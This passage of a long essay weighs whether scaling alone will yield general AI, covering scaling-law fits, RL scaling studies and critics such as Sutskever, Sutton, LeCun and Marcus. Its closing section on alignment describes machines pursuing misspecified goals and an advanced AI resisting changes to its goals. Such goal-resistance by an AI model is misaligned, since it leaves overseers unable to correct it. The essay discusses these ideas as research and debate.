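L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

The part of the loss above the floor has halved. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so this halving took a hundred times as much computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold increase would take about two years, although part of that growth comes from better algorithms.

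The exact constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a graph in the original paper and fitted the same formula again. They found that the published constants did not fit the data well and that the stated margins of error were implausibly narrow. Their own values were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. For the same example, the two sets of constants give these results:

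| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss before the increase | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss after a tenfold rise in size and data | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Total improvement | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The two versions give nearly the same result for a model of the size that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, but they imply different amounts of remaining improvement because their floors differ. This is a problem for long extrapolations, because the floor matters most there and is the hardest part to measure.

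Gwern's extrapolation in 2020 used an older formula, loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is computing power. Unlike the newer formula, it has no floor, so the loss keeps falling towards zero as computing power grows. It gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3 and 1.24 for a model with a thousand times the computing power. Researchers fitted the two formulas to different text, so their losses are not directly comparable.

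### What a lower error promises

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 percent, and a loss of 1.81 means about 16 percent. It is not obvious why an improvement of two percentage points would lead to general AI.

Gwern makes the best case that learning to predict text can lead to understanding. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character of English. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning words and punctuation brings it to between 3 and 4. At about 2 bits, the sentences the program generates begin to make sense. People need about 0.7. The gains shrink as the knowledge behind them becomes less trivial and looks more like understanding. For example, a model that always matches "she" to Janelle saves less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses between "he"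 and "she". If a model ever predicted text as well as a person in every situation, including arguments, plots and exam answers, it would be hard to say what it had failed to understand.

The trouble is that the average loss hides which things a model has learned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token in a thousand can only be predicted by careful reasoning. A model that can't do the reasoning gives that token a probability of 1 percent, and a model that can gives it 90 percent. The difference in average loss is

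(4.61 − 0.11) / 1,000 = 0.0045

In the Chinchilla example, the total improvement was 0.12, about 27 times as much. A model could acquire this whole ability without anyone noticing it in the loss. It could also achieve the full improvement by learning more facts, names and turns of phrase, without learning to reason at all.

Gwern saw this gap, writing that he didn't know what a scaled-up model would learn and that, as far as he knew, nobody else did either. He had also listed ways scaling might have failed. There might not have been enough text in the world, or models might have kept absorbing facts without ever learning anything more abstract. GPT-3 persuaded him that neither had happened so far.

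One of his supporting numbers needs correcting, though. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what another large cut would bring. But the first figure is in bits, and the second appears to be in natural-logarithm units. In those units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. This arguably helps his case, because GPT-3's new abilities came from a smaller improvement than he thought, but it also shows that loss and ability are only loosely connected.

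A pre-training scaling law supports only the fairly narrow claim that a larger model built in the same way will predict similar text better by a roughly known amount. Genewein and colleagues add that such laws have also predicted test scores well over limited ranges, but they mention cases where simple laws fail. Predicting how well a model will do work that its training text barely covers requires further argument.

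### Whether reinforcement learning scales in the same way

RL could provide part of that argument, because it trains a model to complete tasks rather than predict what people wrote. OpenAI published a graph with its o1 model in 2024 showing that contest scores rose steadily with the logarithm of RL training, and Meta reported the same pattern for its Muse Spark model in April 2026. In this pattern, each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points. If the first takes a model from 40 to 50 percent, the next takes it to 60.

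Log-linear growth can't continue forever on a test where the highest score is 100 percent. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve, and theirs is the most thorough public study of the question. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with the earlier formula, the curve is

R(C) = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

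R is the share of problems the model solves, C is the computing power spent on RL, R_0 is the starting score and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computing power at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. Suppose R_0 is 20 percent, R_max is 60 percent and k is 1. The model scores 40 percent at C_mid, 56 percent with ten times as much computing power, and just under 60 percent with a hundred times as much. A straight line through the first two scores, with computing power on a logarithmic scale, would have predicted about 73 percent for the third.

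Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour). They mainly trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. In their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and its prediction for the next 50,000 was close. This supports Amodei against Patel, who suggested to him four months later that no scaling law for RL was publicly known.

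They also found that the ceiling depends on the recipe. The software that generated the model's answers and the software that trained it computed slightly different probabilities because of rounding. Doing the last step of the calculation at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling of their basic recipe from 52 to 61 percent. Larger batches of problems and longer answers also raised it, although both slowed progress at first. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-weight model using one-sixth as much RL training.

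Amodei could fairly count the rounding fix as support for his hypothesis, since it is the sort of numerical adjustment he put sixth and seventh on his list, and Khatri and colleagues built their whole recipe from existing methods. But the fix also means that we can learn little about RL in general from a plateau, because the next adjustment may raise it. A curve that is still rising is similarly uncertain, since nobody outside the laboratory knows where its ceiling is.

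Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two kinds of curve. They trained Alibaba's Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted both curves, and then continued training to 350 steps. The curves were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code bent towards a plateau. Predictions were more accurate for mathematics than for coding and planning. The extension less than doubled the computing power, so it is a weak test of what a tenfold increase would do.

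Cheng and colleagues' other results raise a more serious difficulty for Amodei's claim. Pre-training on broad text tends to improve a model across the board, but RL on mathematics improved some other skills and damaged others. Qwen and Google's Gemma were trained on the same problems, yet on many of these tasks one improved while the other got worse. Amodei could reply that he means training on much more than one or two subjects, and that GPT-1 did not generalize well either. That may be right, but companies hold most of the evidence for it.

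It is also unclear how much RL adds to what a model can already do. When Cheng and colleagues gave each model 1,024 attempts at each mathematics problem, the RL-trained model often solved fewer problems than the original, even though it was more likely to succeed on a single attempt. It used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the original. But 12.7 percent of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, RL raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a strategy is new, and the BoxNet result does not prove that RL creates abilities. Whether RL teaches new abilities or selects among existing ones seems to depend on the task.

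### The argument step by step

Amodei, Gwern and Altman each give only part of the case. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. When developers give a neural network more computing power and data, it gets better at its training objective by a predictable amount.
2. If the training is broad enough, getting better at the objective brings abilities that carry over to new tasks, including tasks whose results nobody can check cheaply.
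3. Developers can obtain the resources they would need to reach general AI in this way.
4. Any obstacle that remains will yield to refinement of the existing methods.

Therefore general AI needs no further discovery, only resources and refinement.

The first premise is well supported for pre-training, and reasonably well supported for RL within a single subject. GPT-2 and GPT-3 support the second, as does Amodei's statement that Anthropic already sees substantial transfer from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't. This is the premise Amodei doubts a little, and the mixed results of Cheng and colleagues suggest he is right to doubt it. The third depends on chips, power, money and data. Sutton's history supports the fourth, because general methods and faster computers overcame several obstacles that had seemed to need special insight.

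All four premises are about building a capable system. Altman also makes a claim about usefulness when he talks of agents joining the workforce. He says the best approach to safety is to release systems gradually and learn from experience. He also treats safety as a subject for its own research, saying it is important for OpenAI to lead the world in safety and alignment research.

The argument depends on the fourth premise more than it seems to, because people can disagree about what counts as "refinement". In 2020 the strong scaling hypothesis was about large networks that learned mostly by prediction. Since then developers have added training on human preferences, reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, long written reasoning and software that lets models act as agents. A supporter of the resources view can call each of these a refinement, since they all use a neural network, an objective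 and a lot of computing power, but a sceptic can call them new ideas that scaling alone did not supply.

If the first general AI turns out to be a team of agents, people could disagree about whether scaling produced it. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reject the idea that enlarging a single model is enough and describe teams of specialized agents as a different paradigm. They argue that one model trained on many unlike tasks has to compromise between them, while a system that sends each task to a specialist does not. Their mathematics assumes that the system almost always picks the right specialist, which may be most of the difficulty, and that the single model can't exploit any structure in its tasks, which underestimates neural networks. But even if they are right, each agent would probably be a language model trained in the usual way. Liao and colleagues would say that scaling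 had failed, even though Amodei could cite the same system as evidence that the big blob of compute had worked.

The same thing would happen if somebody solved continual learning next year with a new rule for updating weights during use. One side would call the rule the missing piece, and the other would call it engineering. If every later invention counts as refinement, no outcome could show that the resources view is wrong, so we can't use it to predict what will happen.

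### A version that could fail

Raising the ceiling on performance isn't enough to make an invention a discovery about the nature of learning. If the old method would have reached the same result with more computing power, the invention is a refinement. Khatri and colleagues estimate a recipe's efficiency separately from its ceiling, the performance it can't exceed however much computing power it gets. The rounding fix raised a ceiling by nine points, but nobody would call it such a discovery.

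Fixing the list of methods in advance works better. In February 2026, when Amodei restated his hypothesis, the methods in public use were neural networks trained by gradient descent, first to predict data and then to increase a reward. Their weights stayed fixed during use, and ordinary software supplied tools, memory and other agents. Changes to size, data, practice tasks, numerical settings and network layout would count as refinements. Using teams of agents would also count as a refinement, which settles Liao and colleagues' case in Amodei's favour. A different learning rule, a different kind of objective, or weights that keep learning from experience after release would count as discoveries.

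The claim is that these methods will be enough to produce general AI by February 2036, the end of Amodei's ten years, if computing power keeps growing at roughly its recent rate. That condition is needed because a war that destroyed the chip factories would delay general AI even if the methods were sufficient. The claim would be wrong if computing power kept growing at that rate and general AI still did not exist by then.

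The case would also fail if general AI arrived sooner but depended on something that was not on the list. Researchers could check this as Khatri and colleagues checked their own recipe, by removing one component at a time and retraining. If a system without the new component still fell well short after a hundred times more training, the component was a discovery. This experiment would be very expensive at full size, but smaller models could give an indication.

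An early test will come well before ten years have passed, since Amodei expects models to handle software engineering from end to end within one or two years, so by early 2028. A miss would hurt his view, but a success would give it only limited support, because code is the easiest kind of work to verify and the second premise is about work that is harder to verify. A more informative test is whether models improve on tasks that were left out of their RL training and that people have to judge, such as research plans or long pieces of writing, as the range of training tasks grows. If those scores rise along with the rest, the second premise is probably true. If they stay flat through two more tenfold increases in RL training while scores on practised tasks keep climbing, then developers are adding skills one at a time, which would seriously weaken the resources view.

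## The case that a basic part of learning is still missing

People who think a basic part of learning is still missing disagree with Amodei, who guesses that it probably doesn't matter how much more text a model needs than a person. They think a system that needs so much practice lacks something every child has, though they disagree about what that is. In their view, larger computers only make the lack harder to notice.

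### The student who practised for 100 hours

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence told Patel that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*).

He started from the puzzle that models did very well on hard tests, but their effect on the economy lagged far behind. A model might introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. Part of his explanation is that developers have to choose what a model practises in RL, whereas in pre-training they use all the text they can get. He suspects that companies unintentionally base the practice tasks on the tests they want their models to do well on. This would do less harm if practice on one task carried over to others.

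Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every known problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Models are like the first student, with even more practice. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever could only answer that some people have "it", which leaves the difference between the two students unexplained.

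Sutskever's main argument is about evolution. People learn to see, walk and handle objects with little practice, but their ancestors needed these skills for millions of years, so much of the knowledge may be inborn. He therefore gives little weight to the fact that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, since their eyesight was probably good enough for driving when they were five. But nobody's distant ancestors did algebra or wrote programs. If people still learn these things quickly and reliably, he concludes, they must have a better method of learning and not just inherited knowledge.

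This is suggestive, but mathematics may depend on older abilities. A pupil learning algebra uses language, reasoning about space and the ability to learn from other people, and evolution could have prepared the brain for all of these even though it could not have prepared it for algebra in particular. Most pupils also need years of teaching.

Sutskever discussed one possible ingredient, a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still talk and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Human emotions may therefore act as a built-in value function. But Sutskever also thinks a model could do the same things without a value function, only more slowly, so he must have something else in mind as the missing principle. He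 says he has opinions about that principle that he can't discuss freely. He also acknowledges that neurons may do more computing than people think, in which case part of the human advantage comes from hardware.

Sutskever doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He expects current work to go some distance and then "peter out", and he expects a system that learns as well as a person in five to twenty years. Soon after the interview he qualified this on X, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). He said that scaling will keep bringing improvements and progress won't stall, but that something important will still be missing. This version is harder to test because rising scores don't count against it.

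### Whether evolution did the pre-training

Amodei replied in his February 2026 interview with Patel that comparing models with people leaves out most of people's preparation. A model starts with random weights, while a baby's brain regions are already connected to its senses. He suggested that pre-training falls somewhere between evolution and a lifetime's learning, and does part of what each does.

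The gap he has to explain is very large. Suppose a child hears or reads 20,000 words a day. By the age of fifteen this comes to

20,000 × 365 × 15 ≈ 1.1 × 10^8 words

Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens are about a trillion words, or nearly ten thousand times as many.

Evolution could have made up part of this difference, but it has very little room in which to pass on what it found. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and each takes 2 bits:

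3 × 10^9 × 2 = 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes

Chinchilla's 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take up nearly 190 times as much space as the human genome, which also has to describe the rest of the body. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit on inherited information the genomic bottleneck. Through their genes, parents can pass on a rough plan of the brain, some rules for learning and a set of drives, but not anything like the contents of a trained network.

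So the evolution analogy partly supports Sutskever. If evolution did prepare people to learn quickly, the result fits into less than a gigabyte. A compact and much better way to learn almost certainly exists, but nobody knows how to write it down.

General AI does not necessarily need to learn from as little data as a child does. Every child has to start again, but a company can train a model once and copy it as often as it likes. If a trillion words of text give a model what the genome gives a child, the inefficiency may be acceptable. This analogy between training text and the genome is therefore a fairly good defence of present methods for knowledge that everybody needs and that people have written down, but a poor one where the data do not exist in advance, as when somebody starts a new job.

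### Sutton and learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, thinks language models are the wrong place for developers to start. He said so in a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*.

Sutton argues that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. Someone who predicts an event can correct the prediction after seeing what happens. A language model in use gets no such correction, because nothing in its situation defines the right thing to say. He also thinks that intelligence requires goals, and that predicting the next token is not a goal because it changes nothing in the world.

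Patel pointed out that developers now add RL, and that a model trained this way reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such a model has a goal in mathematics. But he said that a mathematician can calculate the consequences of a step, while the consequences of an action in the world have to be learned. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* objected that an intelligent servant could pursue someone else's goals, which seems right. But Sutton's point about correction, the stronger part of his case, doesn't depend on whose goals they are.

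In place of language models, he proposes an agent with four parts. One part builds a picture of the present situation, a policy chooses actions, a value function predicts how much reward will follow, and a transition model predicts what each action will lead to. The agent learns the transition model from everything it observes, so it doesn't depend on rare rewards alone.

The value function learns by temporal-difference learning, a method Sutton helped to invent. In its simplest form the rule is

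V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the predicted future reward in situation s, s′ is the next situation, and r is the reward received between the two. The factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50 percent, takes a piece, and then estimates it at 70 percent. The program learns from this change long before the game ends. No reward has arrived yet, so r is 0. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.52. The increase of 0.2 also makes the program more likely to repeat the move.

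Based on the argument in his essay, Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. Language models use enormous amounts of computation, but they also depend on human knowledge, and the internet has a limited amount of it. Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add experience later. Sutton replied that they could in principle, but that in earlier cases people became attached to the human knowledge and were overtaken by those who didn't use it. AlphaZero, for example, learned Go without human games and surpassed AlphaGo.

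But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself. Nobody has a comparable way for a system to practice running a company. A system that tried to learn this from scratch would almost never do anything worth rewarding. Pre-training makes a model sometimes right, which gives reinforcement learning successes to build on.

Sutton also has an argument that would apply even to a model with unlimited text. In what he calls the big world hypothesis, the world is far more complicated than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents, so no company can teach a model in advance what one particular client likes. He and his former student Khurram Javed developed this argument in a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Javed gave the example of a drone that finds its way by echoes, as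 a bat does. To make artificial training data for it, engineers would first have to understand the problem themselves. The interviewer objected that self-driving car companies had trained successfully in simulators. Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators against the real world, and that an agent should learn to do this itself.

The obstacle to learning during use is catastrophic forgetting. Updating all of a model's weights after a single new example damages much of what the model knew. Companies avoid this by collecting many users' data and updating the weights in one large batch, but that doesn't let one user teach a model something specific. Sutton thinks forgetting is "totally curable". He would have the network learn a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights hardly move. He would also keep adding new units with random weights and use training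 to find which are useful, a method called continual backpropagation.

Sutton and his colleagues published continual backpropagation in *Nature* in 2024, but their experiments were mainly about another problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. The experiments are therefore not good evidence that the whole solution works. Javed adds that developers couldn't apply it to an existing model and would have to train a new one.

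In July 2026 the two men announced Oak Lab, a company to try this. Sutton called current deep learning "weak and inefficient", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reports that Oak Lab hopes to run an agent on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed admits that with present memory chips, just storing the planned trillion weights would probably take more than 20 watts.

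### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also thinks a machine must learn how the world behaves, but unlike Sutton, he wants it to learn mostly by watching. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet* lists him among the researchers who call language models a dead end. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. In September 2026, the French publication Alliancy quoted him as saying that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

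One of LeCun's arguments concerns accumulating errors. If each token has a chance e of taking an answer off course, a text of n tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

With e at 0.1 percent and n at 1,000, the formula gives about 37 percent. But it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Models that write out long reasoning often notice a mistake and start again, so the formula is a poor guide to what they can do.

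His other argument is that text leaves out most of what people learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

This is about as much data as all the text used to train a very large language model, so on his account children don't learn from little data. Sutskever disagrees, saying that a five-year-old has seen rather little, mostly the inside of one house. People who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason well, which suggests that the amount of visual data isn't what matters most.

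LeCun set out his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A model that predicts every pixel of a video wastes effort on details nobody could foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary instead. Training works roughly as follows:

1. The developer hides part of a video, for example the next second.
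2. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part x into a list of numbers, s_x.
3. A second encoder turns the hidden part y into another list, s_y.
4. A predictor tries to work out s_y from s_x, sometimes with an extra variable z that stands for what x leaves open.
5. Training reduces the distance between the prediction and s_y:

L = ‖s_y − P(s_x, z)‖²

Because the encoders learn too, they can leave out the leaves and keep the car. But if both produced the same numbers for every video, the loss would be zero and the system would have learned nothing. Developers prevent this by requiring the summaries to differ between videos, or by letting the second encoder follow the first only slowly.

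To act, the system needs a predictor that also takes a proposed action as input. It can then predict the summaries that several sequences of actions would lead to, compare them with a goal, and carry out the best sequence. Meta tested this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of video of robot arms. It could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is evidence that the approach works, but only on simple tasks. A million hours is also more than sixty times what a four-year-old has seen, so the architecture does not yet learn as efficiently as a child.

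LeCun's forecasting record is also mixed. In 2022 he said that no model trained on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were soon answering correctly when asked what would happen.

### Chollet on efficiency and Marcus on symbols

François Chollet thinks that researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he distinguished skill from intelligence, which he defined as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. With enough data or built-in knowledge, a developer can "buy" any level of skill. Left out of his full formula are the weights for different tasks and skill levels, but its core is

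intelligence ∝ average over tasks of GD / (P + E)

GD is the difficulty of generalizing from the training examples to the test, P is the relevant prior knowledge, and E is the experience the system needed. Scaling up usually raises E along with skill, so it may leave intelligence unchanged.

Sutskever's students give a rough example. If neither knew anything relevant beforehand, the one who practised for 100 hours is a hundred times as efficient as the one who needed 10,000. If both began with knowledge worth 1,000 hours of practice, their totals are 1,100 and 11,000 hours, and the first is only ten times as efficient. How much more efficient people are than models therefore depends heavily on how much knowledge we assume people inherit through evolution, and nobody knows how to measure that.

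Chollet proposes systems that search for a short program to explain a few examples, using a neural network to choose which programs to try first. The network is meant to limit the combinatorial explosion that made earlier search methods impractical. He co-founded a company, Ndea, to work on this. He also created the ARC puzzles, which people can solve from a handful of examples, though models' scores on them have risen steeply.

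Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that intelligence needs symbols, meaning variables that can stand for anything, and operations on those variables. As evidence, he described a simple network in 1998 that learned to copy binary numbers by training only on even numbers, which end in 0. When it received an odd number, it tended to get the last digit wrong, and more even examples would not have helped. By contrast, a person or a one-line program can apply the rule "output equals input" to any number.

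Different data would have helped, though, and so would a different design. Today's language models apply the same weights at every position in a text, which makes copying much easier to learn. Marcus could fairly reply that people had to think of this design.

In an October 2025 keynote, reported in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI* (Buntz, 2026), Marcus argued that scaling laws are observations and, like Moore's law, can run out. He cited Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as disappointments. Both are 2025 models, and much stronger ones have followed, so these disappointments don't show that scaling had stopped working. His other complaint, that models make foolish mistakes on unfamiliar problems, is about reliability, which matters as much for useful systems as for capable ones.

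Marcus wants hybrid systems with separate parts for different kinds of thinking. His favourite AI system is DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of biological molecules, and he suggests that general AI may not be the right goal for now. Belova, Kansal and colleagues take a similar position in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026). They argue that language models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, because people had already supplied precise concepts and rules in those fields. For medicine or law, they would build explicit maps of facts and relations, then use them to generate training examples for small specialist models.

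Their proposal still trains language models in a mostly familiar way. Ordinary language models can also write and run programs, so they can use symbols without a new kind of learning. Marcus nevertheless counts such combinations as support for hybrid systems.

### Patel and learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel's objection comes from trying to use the models. He told Amodei that he had spent years building tools for tasks such as choosing the best clips from an interview transcript. A model might do a seven-out-of-ten job, but he had no way to help it get better. He still hires video editors, who are valuable because they learn over several months what he and his audience like. Scaling up gives a new model more general ability from the start, but its weights still don't change as it works.

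Amodei expects models to do most of this learning within a long context. The context is everything the model can take into account at once, and he notes that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. An engineer may need six months to get to know a company's programs, while a model can read them at the start of a task. Patel thinks programming is a special case because the code is a written record of what a newcomer has to learn, and few other jobs have such a record.

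A rough calculation shows how far a million tokens goes. Someone who read 250 words a minute, full time, for six months would read

250 × 60 × 40 × 26 = 15.6 million words

or about 20 million tokens, twenty times the context Amodei described. But nobody reads continuously at work, and notes could replace much of the original material. Amodei says that longer contexts are an engineering problem. Patel replies that context lengths grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023, then stayed in roughly the same range for about two years, and that users report worse results when the context gets very long. Amodei answers that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than they later offer to users.

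Context length is probably the smaller problem. A long context is well suited to facts, such as which jokes an editor's employer always cuts, but it is less clear that it can replace practice when the work requires a skill the model lacks. Javed mentions people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk. Over two or three years, they learn to walk again by watching their feet. They are replacing a skill they had relied on since childhood, and there is little reason to think they could do so just by reading instructions.

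Amodei also thinks developers have a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, though he believes present methods might reach his "country of geniuses" without it. He guesses, at about even odds, that a model will match a video editor with six months' experience in one to three years.

Patel thinks continual learning is missing, but he still expects language models to reach general AI first and then build successors along Sutton's lines. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he later compared human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but was still worth burning.

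### What would prove them wrong

Chollet and Marcus have each named results that would count against their views. Chollet wrote in 2024 that general AI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. In the same month, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The list includes writing a large program without bugs and making a Nobel-quality discovery. The other tests in this table follow from each man's arguments, but he has not proposed them himself.

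| Who | What would count against him |
|---|---|
| Sutskever | A model built with present methods masters an unfamiliar field with about as much practice as a capable person |
| Sutton | A system that starts from human text keeps learning from its own experience, and beats systems that start without it |
| LeCun | A model that only predicts tokens plans well in unfamiliar physical situations |
| Chollet | Nobody can devise tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI |
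| Marcus | AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 |
| Patel | A model with fixed weights improves at a job over six months as much as a new employee does |

The tests of Sutskever's and Patel's claims are the most useful, because a company could run them now and the result would not depend on a definition of general AI. A fair test would need a subject or an employer that hardly appears in the training data.

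### Agreement about the fault and disagreement about the cause

The people who think something basic is missing disagree with one another. Sutton once wrote to Marcus to salute his long criticism of language models, but Marcus wants people to build more structure into AI, and Sutton has spent decades arguing that such structure eventually holds it back. LeCun wants a system to learn mainly by observation, with as little RL as possible, while Sutton sees RL as the foundation. Sutton also thinks deep learning needs a thorough reworking, whereas Sutskever accused Patel of a "lack of faith in deep learning" when Patel suggested that value functions might be too difficult to learn. Even the founders of Oak Lab differ in emphasis. Sutton says language models start from the wrong place, while Javed says developers can do as much pre-training as they like, provided the model keeps learning afterwards.

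These proposals can't all be right about what matters most, so at least some of the six men are wrong about the cause. They could still be right that something is missing, just as doctors can agree that a patient is ill before they agree on the disease. But their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent opinions would be, because they are all reacting to the same failures in the same few models.

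There may also be no single missing part, though Patel suspects that poor sample efficiency and the lack of continual learning are related, and Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, expects that learning has a simple core no one has discovered yet. If they are right, one discovery could fix several weaknesses at once. If the weaknesses are separate, developers may fix them one at a time with longer contexts, better practice tasks and better memory. In that case, the resources view would still be correct, even though everyone who holds the missing-piece view had identified a real fault.

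The best-supported part of the case is that current models generally do not go on learning from each user after training. Almost nobody disputes this, and Anthropic is working on the problem too. It is much less certain that a solution will require a new principle, since nobody has yet built a system that learns as broadly as a language model and more efficiently. Javed expects any new approach to perform worse than language models at first, and thinks this prevents the large companies from pursuing one. If he is right, the lack of such a system is only weak evidence that none can be built, but investors in Oak Lab will also find it hard to tell an early stage from a failure.

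## The case that goals and values are the hard part

Amodei and Sutton disagree about how to make a machine capable. People who think goals are the hard part expect somebody to build a capable machine, by whatever method, before anybody knows how to give it acceptable goals. They think faster progress on capability only leaves less time for alignment.

Here, a machine has a "goal" if people can predict its behaviour better by assuming that it steers towards some result than by listing its reactions one by one. A chess program has a goal in this sense, though it has no feelings about winning.

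### From Wiener to Russell

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made an early version of the case in the *Science* paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued, against a common belief, that machines can produce more than people put into them and so do not always stay under human control. Checkers programs already adjusted their strategy by reviewing past games, and after 10 to 20 hours they could beat the people who had programmed them. Such machines may also work too fast for their operators to follow, so the operators might learn that something was wrong only after the damage was done.

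One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Another is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It would have to practise on a war game, because getting enough experience from real wars would wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

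Wiener's warning doesn't apply to an owner who checks the warehouse every week, because that owner can give rather careless instructions and correct them later. But he doubted that people would keep this kind of control. He compared them to slave owners, who want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and he thought nobody could have both completely.

A machine more intelligent than the bottle factory might not have better goals, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which is a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In his best-known example, a machine far more intelligent than any person has only one final goal, to make paperclips.

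The thesis is about what is possible. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, stresses that he needs to claim only that somebody could program an AI with stable and overwhelming final goals. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, starting with AIXI, an ideal agent whose reward comes from outside, and moving on to agents that could physically exist. If Bostrom and Armstrong are right, intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but it doesn't follow that the machines people build will have bad ones.

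Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* addressed the practical problem of giving a machine the right values, known as the value-loading problem. A programmer who wants a machine to make people happy has to define happiness, then define the words in her definition, and so on until she reaches operations that a computer can perform. No philosopher has managed this. If she gave the machine a cruder goal, such as making people smile, it might paralyse their faces into smiles. It is also hard to find the right time to give a machine its values, because a simple machine cannot yet represent an idea like happiness, and an advanced one might resist a change to its goals.

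In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, blamed the usual way of building AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimize. He would have the machine aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do. Its uncertainty would then give it a reason to let people stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan is equally likely to be worth 30 or −10 to the machine's owner. If the machine goes ahead at once, the expected value is

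0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × (−10) = 10

If it asks first, and the owner knows which it is, she stops the bad plan:

0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15

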